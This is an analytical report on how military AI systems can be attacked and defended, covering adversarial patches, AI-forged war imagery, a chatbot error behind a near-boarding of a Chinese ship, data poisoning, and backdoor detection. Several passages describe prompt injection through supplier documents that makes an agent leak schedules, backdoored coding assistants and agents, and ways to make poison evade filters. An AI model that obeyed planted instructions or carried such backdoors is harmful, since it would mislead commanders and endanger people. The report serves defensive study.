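When a patch defeats a narrow detector, a box is missing from the screen, whereas a fooled vision-language model writes a complete description of something that is not there. In the unsafe-content test, the fooled models supported their verdicts with harmless details, and one violent picture was described as people walking near a wall. An analyst who receives only the text would find nothing odd in it, and if another model summarises that text, the mistake can become harder to trace to the picture that would expose it.

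*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical patch that produced such errors in vision-language models adapted for infrared cameras. These cameras record heat, so a pattern that is clear in visible light may not show up. The researchers therefore used a grid of smooth curved lines, which is easier to make and to attach, for example to clothing. A single patch made the models worse at classifying images, writing captions and answering questions. It still had some effect in real scenes, though the researchers acknowledge limits there and against defences.

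Three of the co-authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. This shows that a Chinese military institute takes part in open research on such attacks, not that China's forces have a patch ready for use. The paper describes the work as an audit of robustness. The attack requires access to the target model's internal description of each image, which commercial services do not normally reveal.

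### Fabricated evidence

People can make false evidence without knowing anything about the model that will process it. During the 2026 war between Iran and a US-Israeli alliance, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures of what it called a destroyed US radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers traced the picture to a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, taken the year before, that had been altered with AI. A row of cars stood in exactly the same positions in both versions.

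The picture was false, but part of the claim may have been true. The Financial Times found that genuine imagery from the satellite company Planet Labs showed damage to the American system, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. An analyst who exposed the forgery and concluded from it that the radar was intact would therefore have been wrong.

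Forgeries are also easy to attach to real events. On 8 and 9 April, days after CBS News reported that an Iranian attack had injured 15 Americans at an air base in Kuwait, an aerial picture of a burning "US base in Kuwait" spread online. *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that Full Fact compared the buildings with satellite images of that base and three others and found no match. Full Fact also found that the picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. If an enemy used a tool that adds no such watermark, fact-checkers would have only the layout to check.

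The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated videos and images about the war in its first two weeks. Der Spiegel removed several images, very likely AI-generated, that had reached German databases through two trusted photo agencies. A filter that blocks propaganda sites can miss a forgery published by a reputable source, so a model that searches the web may still retrieve it.

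Even the reference pictures that people use to check suspected forgeries could become less reliable. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* that in July 2026 Google added AI-generated imagery to its satellite pictures, then paused the feature after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected.

Voices and documents can be faked too. Reality Defender's *Russian Propaganda Network Impersonates Major US News Outlets* describes an August 2025 campaign that used cloned voices and posed as outlets including the BBC and ABC News. If software transcribes such a recording before a language model reads it, the transcript leaves out any unnatural sound in the voice. Converting a forged order to text likewise removes its paper, stamp and signature. The model then has to judge the evidence by its content, which a competent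 forger will have made plausible.

The targets in all these cases were members of the public, and none of the reports describes a military model that was misled by a forged picture.

### The NATO experiment

*Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, describes a late 2025 exercise with two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency. The exercise tested fabricated evidence on military staff rather than on a model. Experienced operational planners received verified reports that there was no imminent threat from a fictional region, along with a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action based on the video.

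Reality Defender, which sells software that detects deepfakes, made the false material for the exercise and concludes that armed forces need such software at every level of command. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* relies on the company's post and gives no independent confirmation. NATO does not appear to have published its own account, though its Allied Command Transformation lists the wider series of exercises, the Innovation Continuum, on its website. The number of participants is not public.

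Without the number of planners, the result is little more than an anecdote, since three planners in one room would be weak evidence compared with thirty working separately. The company also mentions no comparison group that worked without the video, and the planners faced hostile analytic tools at the same time, so the video may not have been the only cause. The story is still plausible, because vivid footage can easily outweigh a dry report when people have little time. It would be unwise to assume that an officer reviewing a model's output will catch a forgery the model has missed.

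### Admiral Bradley's warning

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said at a symposium in Honolulu in August 2026 that simple AI tools are undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). He said this could make it harder for the United States to "generate that unity of effort" to deter or defend against an attack. He added that his own staff had played tricks on him with AI, and that people outside the group probably could not have told the difference.

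Bradley's concern is partly that commanders who learn that any picture may be false may hesitate over a true one. An enemy can then benefit without deceiving anybody about a particular fact. A 2023 study of deepfakes in the war in Ukraine found people dismissing real footage as fake, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*.

Bradley also warned of AI agents that attack the data itself, and said the government was working to protect its datasets and systems against attacks "that are coming". He was making a forecast and described no incident. An agent that broke into a military archive could alter its pictures, which would remove the main obstacle to pixel-level attacks. The article's often-repeated line about "synthetic voices, cloned faces, and entire fake identities" comes from an unnamed counter-intelligence official, not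 from him.

### Which is easier, and would a person notice?

| Attack | Cost | Knowledge of the model | Would a human check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered picture file | Low: public software and a graphics card | Little, since public models can stand in for the target | Usually, if the person looks at the picture |
| Printed patch | Low for the print, higher for getting it into place | A lot, for the best results | Usually, at close range, because the patch looks odd and the vehicle is still visible |
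| Written instruction in the scene | Very low | Little | Usually, if the person sees the sign |
| Fabricated picture, voice or document | Little or nothing | None | Often only by comparison with independent evidence |

Fabrication is the easier choice for most enemies because it costs almost nothing and still works when the target changes models. An altered picture is more useful against a force that sorts its images with software, because the people who might notice the trick never open the file. Fu and colleagues made their altered images on gaming graphics cards, so a state could easily get the equipment, but the attacker still needs some skill and a way to get the file to the model.

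Showing the original picture beside the model's description would expose most altered images but would do little against a good forgery. Detecting one requires a second source that the enemy does not control. Armed forces with their own satellites are much better placed to get one than journalists, who depend on companies for images. During the Iran war, Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, The Decoder reports, and its competitor Vantor withheld images of US and allied bases. But armed forces also have little time to check. An intelligence official told Defense One about a system for operators that combines dozens, if not thousands, of data sources and updates every 15 minutes, which leaves little time for the building-by-building comparison that exposed the picture from Kuwait.

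## What could these attacks do to defence, and does rapid adoption add to the danger?

A corrupted answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, so the damage depends largely on who checks the answer and what they compare it with. Ordinary errors lead to harm in much the same way, so past errors are some of the best evidence of what an attack could do.

### Intelligence summaries and the Chinese ship

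In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). This was an error rather than a known attack, and none of the accounts mentions a planted document or a tampered model.

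Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

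Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, and called it off.

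The analyst or a colleague could have caught the mistake much earlier by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest before the report went out. If a note had said that a chatbot identified the cargo, commanders would have known what to check. Instead, the second use of AI made the claim look like finished work. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

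An attacker could have exploited the same gaps by planting a false statement about the cargo on a website that the chatbot would search. The attacker need not have been China or Iran, since a third party might want the two powers to clash. The check that caught the error might also have failed. An official can catch a conclusion the chatbot invented by going back to the sources and finding nothing to support it. But if an enemy has forged a source, the official finds a document containing the same claim as the report, and may approve the operation with more confidence than before.

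All the coverage relies on one CNN story, so the number of articles doesn't make the account more reliable. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying. Some later articles also changed details. A headline in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to nuclear arms on board, but the report concerned components. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says the cargo was going to Iran, but CNN did not say where the ship was bound. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The Maritime Executive's view that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident is easier to defend.

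### Targeting, logistics and software

Targeting-support software suggests where to look, and people decide what to strike. The US military, quoted in Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*, says AI generates "points of interest" for analysts within a rigorous process that follows policy, doctrine and law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 human-rights groups, objects that such systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out.

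A human check can miss bad data. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), critics allege that a US strike on a school in the Iran war relied on out-of-date information. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it reportedly did not notice the mistake. This too would be an error, not an attack, but an enemy could produce the same result by altering a building's record. A reviewer could stop such a strike by checking a recent picture, a list of protected sites or a crew's own view of the building, but not by checking only the record the software used.

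These checks also cover only the targets that the system proposes, so nobody reviews a missile launcher that it left out. An enemy who wants to protect a launcher therefore faces fewer human checks than one who wants to provoke a strike on a school. To catch the omission, somebody would have to search the original images independently, and militaries buy the software partly to avoid that work.

An attack on logistics would usually take longer to cause harm. Suppose an AI tool forecasts how many spare parts each air base will need, and an enemy has altered some maintenance records or hidden an instruction in a supplier's delivery note. The tool then orders too few fuel pumps for one base. In peacetime, there would normally be time for a supply sergeant who knows the usual quantity to question the order, and for a stock count to reveal the shortage before any aircraft was grounded. In a crisis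 there may not be time for either check, and a pump on another continent could take weeks to arrive.

An enemy might gain more from reading logistics data than from corrupting it. A large fuel delivery can reveal where a force is about to operate, so an injected instruction that made an agent send the delivery schedule outside the network could do serious harm without changing any orders. Checking stock counts would not reveal the leak. Someone would have to block the outgoing message or notice it in the agent's log.

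Flawed code written by an AI coding assistant can stay in service after a force replaces the assistant. For example, a backdoor in the assistant, or an instruction hidden in a project file, could make it write a login check that accepts one extra password. A second programmer might notice the flaw in review, or an automated scanner might recognise it. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, because they mostly check whether a program does what it should, not whether it does anything else. If the flaw gets through, the attacker still needs a network connection to the program to exploit it, so isolating the program is the last barrier.

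An agent that runs commands itself skips most of these steps. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained issued a command to download and run an attacker's program. Unless the agent had to ask permission, no reviewer would see the command before it ran, and the main protection would be a block on the download.

### When everyone relies on one model

Armed forces often rely on numbers to catch mistakes, hoping that if a false report fools one analyst, another will object. Suppose a false report fools each of ten analysts one time in ten, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that it fools all ten is

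0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 = 0.1^10

or once in ten billion cases. If all ten accept the answer of one model, and the report fools that model one time in ten, then it fools all ten analysts one time in ten.

Real analysts are never fully independent, because they read many of the same reports and have similar training. The last column of the table therefore assumes that they work independently in 99% of cases and all rely on the same model in the other 1%.

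| | Independent analysts | One shared model | Shared model in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of analysts fooled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the report fools at least one | 65% | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that it fools six or more | 0.015% | 10% | 0.11% |
| Chance that it fools all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Sharing a model makes mistakes happen together but does not by itself increase their average number, which is the same in every column. In nine cases out of ten, the office with the shared model has no mistakes and no disagreements, so it may look more reliable than the office where somebody is usually wrong. Even a little sharing removes most of the protection against unanimous error. In the last column, such an error is about ten million times as likely as among independent analysts.

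If a better model were fooled by the false report only one time in a hundred, the average number of analysts fooled would fall to a tenth of what it was. But an enemy who found an attack that worked could use it again, and it would keep fooling everyone who relied on the model until somebody noticed.

Every US combatant command already uses the Maven Smart System, the journalist Katrina Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Tools with different names may also run on the same model. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in Hindustan Times and Israel National News). If two offices compare answers from different tools and find that they agree, both answers could still have come from the same model.

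Buying from a second vendor gives some independence, but less than it seems. Dziemian and colleagues found that selected attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model in their competition worked on the others at least 44% of the time. If an attack works on the first model 10% of the time, and on the second in 44% of those cases, it works on both 4.4% of the time. If each model failed 10% of the time, independently of the other, the figure would be 1%.

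Models trained on the same sources may share a weakness, and analysts who use those sources may share it too. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) points out that Wikipedia, scientific collections, public datasets and model repositories now inform both human analysts and AI systems. For example, if someone corrupts a Wikipedia page used to train a model, an analyst who checks the model's claim against that page may find the same error and take it as confirmation.

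Hershkovitz treats data poisoning as a supply-chain problem. Governments and armed forces rely on data and models that they do not fully control, and an attacker can corrupt these at the source without breaking into a classified system. One corrupted source can then affect many users, who never see the original manipulation. He lists targeting and reconnaissance systems among those at risk, and warns that poisoning could lie dormant until a crisis, leaving the defender unsure whether a model has been corrupted. He also counts as data poisoning false material that a model retrieves but was not trained on.

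His account of how these attacks could work is stronger than his evidence from actual cases. The memorandum concludes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, citing four cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, whose behaviour users changed in 2016; the work on Wikipedia and LAION; the Pravda network; and a study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin. None of them involves a military system, and the Wikipedia and LAION work only tested whether an attack was feasible.

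New sources of military data can lengthen the supply chain. War on the Rocks reports that in August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which lets it train military models on battlefield data. The data is valuable because it comes from a real war, but that also means Russian forces have had a chance to influence it, if only by putting decoys in front of Ukrainian cameras. Nobody appears to have alleged that they corrupted it, but British developers would need to know how Ukraine checked it.

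### Could an attack on AI set off a wider conflict?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much attacks on AI change relations between states. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and published on 29 September, treats these attacks as a threat to strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating.

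RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises what researchers found by working through five scenarios. The first finding is that if allies and adversaries believe an enemy can corrupt British military AI, they will have less faith in British defence. This holds even if the belief is false, so a state might gain something merely by claiming to have planted a backdoor. The researchers also think that attacks on AI may favour attackers over defenders.

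Their findings on trust and attribution start from the difficulty of telling an attack from an ordinary malfunction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headquarters sees 1,000 serious AI errors in a year and enemies cause ten of them. An officer who always blames an enemy will be wrong 99% of the time, while one who never does will miss all ten attacks. In a crisis, the officer has reason to think attacks have become more common, but a false accusation is also more dangerous. RAND adds that the spread of the technology to non-state groups makes attackers even harder to identify.

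Some communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state that attacks the AI in an opponent's conventional command system could accidentally damage the opponent's nuclear command system. The opponent might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that, even without an attack, AI outside nuclear systems can shorten the time leaders have to decide, and that a recommendation they cannot inspect can bias them towards acting.

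RAND's scenarios help trace how a crisis might unfold, but they do not measure how likely one is. The near-boarding of the ship supports the concern about miscalculation, because if American troops had boarded it, Beijing would have had to decide whether a chatbot's mistake was the real reason or only an excuse.

The more sceptical study is Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026), which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, however, because interference with data or models could affect NATO's ability to see, decide and act once its operations depend on them. She considers humans the most vulnerable part of the system, since they fall for phishing and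 may lose skills as they delegate more to machines.

A commentary from the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, takes the opposite view, that AI-enabled systems are open to cyber attack in ways that traditional military platforms are not. Which view is right depends on what counts as a new kind of vulnerability. Feeding an enemy false information through a source it trusts is a very old tactic. But prompt injection may never be fully curable, as David C argued, and a weakness that its owner can reduce but not repair calls for different planning.

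Kunertova and RAND disagree less about escalation than their main conclusions suggest, because they studied different kinds of attack. In a workshop for Kunertova's report, participants ranked possible responses to an imaginary AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and judged a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over NATO territory unacceptable. Kunertova concludes that the target, damage and casualties drive escalation, whether or not a weapon uses AI. RAND studied attacks on AI systems, which may leave nobody sure what happened. Kunertova shares that concern, writing that complex systems can fail in ways that make foreign interference hard to distinguish from a malfunction.

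An earlier RAND study is a better reason for doubt. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from the Pentagon's image-recognition systems. They judged many of them infeasible because the attacker would need an impractical amount of knowledge about the system and access to it. That conclusion still fits the printed patches that work only at close range, but it applies less well to text attacks on language models, which need much less knowledge and access.

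### From caution to "AI-first"

In 2024, American intelligence officials were openly suspicious of generative AI. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said it was best to treat such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. Fortune (2024), which quoted him, also noted that adversaries could poison the models.

In January 2026, by contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a memo directing the department to become "AI-first" and to experiment with leading American models, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. In a speech announcing the new AI Acceleration Strategy, he promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The memo also aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to AI models "at all classification levels", according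 to Hindustan Times.

The contrast is real, but practice changed less than it suggests. Mulchandani and Hegseth had different jobs in different organisations. Thousands of analysts across 18 intelligence agencies were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarised documents and answered questions, while Mulchandani was warning about its weaknesses. Osiris read only unclassified material that was public or commercially available. This limited the secrets it could leak, but open sources are also the easiest for an enemy to write to. The chatbot in the ship case combined such sources with secret intelligence, so a falsehood from the open web could seem more credible because it appeared beside secret material.

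The near-boarding happened within months of the memo, but the timing does not prove that haste caused it. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, so it may have been in use before January. One of CNN's sources also said similar mistakes had occurred since such tools began spreading through the government. The effect of haste is easier to judge by looking at what gets left out when adoption is rushed.

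Testing takes time because serious errors are rare. If a summarising tool makes a dangerous mistake in one document in 1,000, a trial with 300 documents has a 74% chance of finding none. A tester would need about 3,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even rarer errors matter at GenAI.mil's scale. If half a million people each asked one question a day, and one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous mistake, there would be 50 such answers every day.

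Haste can also affect how developers design a system. The European Leadership Network notes that making AI more resilient often means giving up some performance, and that fixing one weakness can worsen another. A team with a close deadline will find performance easier to demonstrate than resilience. But even with extra months of ordinary testing, testers would be unlikely to find a backdoor, because they would have to guess its trigger. Rushed testing therefore increases the danger from errors and spoofing more than the danger from poisoned training data.

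**User training** matters because the user is often the first who could notice a wrong answer. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence in what they already believe. Trained analysts may do better than the people in these studies, but they also work under more pressure.

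Many military users have also had little practice. TechRadar reports that 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even if the total was 90 million, that would average only about 70 prompts per person, or one every two days. Some people use the portal constantly, so many others must have used it only a few times. Whatever their formal training, they will have had little chance to learn where it goes wrong.

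**Agents built by non-specialists** add another risk. GenAI.mil had more than 100,000 agents by July 2026. A clerk who builds one to sort messages may not realise that any sender can try to give it instructions. The clerk may also give it access to a whole shared folder because that is simpler than choosing files. After the clerk changes posts, the agent may keep running with nobody who understands it. Most of these agents probably do simple work and could do little damage. Identifying the ones that could do more is difficult, and it gets harder when people build agents faster than anyone reviews them.

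**Reliance on few vendors** makes it harder to stop using a suspect model. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that, within hours of announcing that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with their help. That dispute was political, but the military would face the same problem if it discovered a backdoor just before an operation, and would have to either keep using a model it no longer trusted or work without it.

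Allies depend indirectly on the same companies. War on the Rocks describes worries in Westminster about an American "kill switch" for technology Britain relies on. Dependence on these vendors also carries a physical risk, because they run their models in data centres that an enemy can attack. In March 2026 Iranian forces struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*.

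### The case for speed

Delaying adoption also has drawbacks, most obviously military ones. A commentary in Dawn says that US Central Command carried out 900 strikes on Iran in 12 hours, and that people could not have planned them without AI. The claim about AI is hard to check, because planners can prepare targets long before the first strike. The strikes averaged one every 48 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. The War on the Rocks article, which is mainly a call for safeguards, accepts that AI has sped up target selection in Ukraine and Iran and freed people for more complex work.

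Homeland Security Newswire reports that Russia and China are also adopting sophisticated decision-support systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find American bases. A force that waited for a model without weaknesses would never adopt one, and might lose people whom faster analysis could have saved.

Fear of falling behind can also mislead governments. In one of Kunertova's scenarios, they overestimate the near-term benefits of AI and race for "phantom" advantages that make everyone less secure. War on the Rocks points out that much smaller forces have held their own with cheap, precise systems, so the most advanced software does not guarantee an advantage. The benefit of speed also depends on the task. Saving a few minutes may save lives when a missile is incoming, but not when someone is preparing an awards package.

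The vendors' security work is a stronger argument for moving quickly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can fund large security teams and constant test attacks on their own models, which a military office building its own tool usually cannot. Their newer models also tend to resist planted instructions better, as Gemini 3 Pro did than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A force that spent a year approving the older model would have ended up with the weaker one. This favours fast updates to a tool already in use, but a vendor cannot test how a particular headquarters will use its model or whether an analyst will check the answer.

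Finally, staff who have no approved tool may use an unapproved one. The popularity of NIPRGPT showed that there was plenty of demand before GenAI.mil. Someone who pastes a draft order into a public chatbot sends it outside the department's control, and investigators may never find out. An approved portal keeps the data in an environment cleared for it and can record what the user asked, which would be valuable after a suspected attack.

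This is a good reason to give people access quickly, but the department does not have to trust the results as quickly. An analyst can have a chatbot on the first day and still be required to check its conclusions against the original documents before putting them in an intelligence report. In the ship case, that would have meant reading the manifest before the aircraft took off.

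## Which defences work, and how well?

Checking a chatbot's claim against the original document works whether an enemy caused the error or the model made it unaided. Most technical defences protect only one stage of a model's development or use, so an attacker who can reach another stage can bypass them.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives official advice on protecting training data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI and four other agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Its basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, so a developer who records the hash when data arrives can compute it again before training to check whether anyone has altered the file.

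A digital signature also shows who approved a dataset. The approver signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The agencies want developers to sign the original data, and anyone who later changes it to sign the new version. A ledger that accepts new entries but no deletions then records the data's provenance. A developer should stop and audit the database if it fails its certificate check before a training run.

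These measures would expose an intruder who swapped files in storage, and they make an insider's changes traceable. They do not show that the data was harmless when somebody first signed it, because a contractor can put a valid signature on poisoned examples. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed records of who made a picture and how they edited it. These records cannot show on their own whether the picture is true.

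Hashes also work against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60. The publisher of a list of web addresses attaches a hash of each item, and developers discard any download that doesn't match. This also removes harmless pages that have changed since they were hashed, but the loss is usually small. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying articles in random order or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. Both methods depend on somebody recognising a bad edit, and the agencies concede that subtle ones are harder to catch.

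Data from ordinary web crawling has no trusted first copy to hash, so the agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This hinders an attacker with one website much more than it hinders the Pravda network, which posts the same articles on many sites at once.

### What filtering buys

Developers can also run software that removes suspicious documents before training, such as those with unusual statistical patterns. At web scale, the agencies call this "a best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method. If a filter catches a share c of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant

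documents planted = 250 / (1 − c)

in the raw data. The last column of the table applies the 0.13% survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments posted on randomly chosen pages, and assumes that the new filter comes on top of the ordinary quality filters in that estimate.

| Share of poison caught | Poisoned documents needed in the raw data | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | about 190,000 |
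| 90% | 2,500 | about 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | about 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | about 190 million |

If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker therefore has to plant a hundred times as many. That could stop someone who relies on posting comments, but a state with its own websites could still publish enough. The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, or about 25,000 every two and a half days. Developers commonly remove duplicates, so exact copies would be of little use, but a language model can reword a text cheaply.

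The formula also overstates the filter's effectiveness because it treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught. An attacker can run drafts through a public filter and publish only those that pass. Poison written as ordinary prose, like the false technical fact that Hu and colleagues used, is also hard for a filter to detect.

Good web pages are plentiful, so a filter that wrongly removes 1% of them does little damage. The developer can therefore set the filter to reject anything doubtful.

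Filtering is more useful for fine-tuning data, because the attacker has less room to compensate by adding more poisoned examples. In the experiment where 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 planted a backdoor, a filter that removed 99% of poisoned examples would have forced the attacker to submit 9,000 to get 90 through, a number equal to more than a third of the dataset. One person could also read all 24,500 examples in about 400 hours, at one a minute, but might not notice a trigger that is an ordinary English phrase.

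Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a developer gains more by training on the most trusted data last than by collecting more of it. This weakens the agencies' advice, published earlier the same year, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A force that downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data, but it can examine the model's parameters. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether this can reveal a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests. The organisers prepared clean and backdoored models and tested research teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The contests began with image classifiers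 and later covered language models.

The teams settled on two main methods. One of these, **weight analysis**, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has known examples to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

In **trigger inversion**, software searches for a small addition to the input that reliably changes the model's answer, because such an addition may be a trigger. This was arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models, but it needs far more computing. Text is harder to search than images because software can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a word outright.

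Reese and colleagues report results as an AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 contest on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors scored 1. The organisers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the lowest score was close to 0.5.

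The test covered only twelve models, and an earlier contest on question answering found a smaller effect, with weaker backdoors lowering the median detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker could deliberately plant an unreliable backdoor to make it harder to detect. A trigger that works one time in three would be useless for a single decisive moment but good enough against a tool that people use every day.

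False alarms persisted throughout the programme. One cause was weaknesses that a model develops without any attacker, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut, so the alarm is useful. But it is not evidence of sabotage, and a force that treated it as such might accuse an innocent supplier.

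The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues say that the size of today's language models and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. Later results are somewhat more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that had a backdoor for writing insecure code. It may miss triggers that depend on context, and backdoors that the attacker has trained not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

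Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%, at the 95% confidence level. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose a force screens 1,000 models, five of which have a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It will probably find four of the five and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 will be genuine.

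False-alarm rates can also change when a model comes from an unfamiliar source, and a military buyer will often not know how such a model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's parameters. At first it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model among 50 suspect models. But its margin for error was smaller on model families other than the one used to develop it, and for one of those families, Qwen, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

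Some detectors can help investigators search for a backdoor's trigger without identifying the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of the model from *Sleeper Agents*, with a trigger built around the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious inputs. None of them set off the backdoor, but a tester could have used them to narrow the search. The researchers chose another of their test models because its trigger had the clearest meaning, and the method may provide fewer clues when the trigger is a random string of characters.

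### Repairing or replacing a suspect model

Once a backdoor is found, it still has to be removed. Ordinary training on clean data has removed some backdoors but not others, as the experiments on persistence showed, so TrojAI's teams also tried specialised repairs. One, called selective amnesia, first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels. This erases both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. A second round of training with correct labels then restores that ability.

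TrojAI scored repairs to backdoored classifiers by

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

where A is the attack success rate and C is accuracy on clean inputs. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. That may look like a good score, but an enemy who could use the trigger ten times would still have a 65% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

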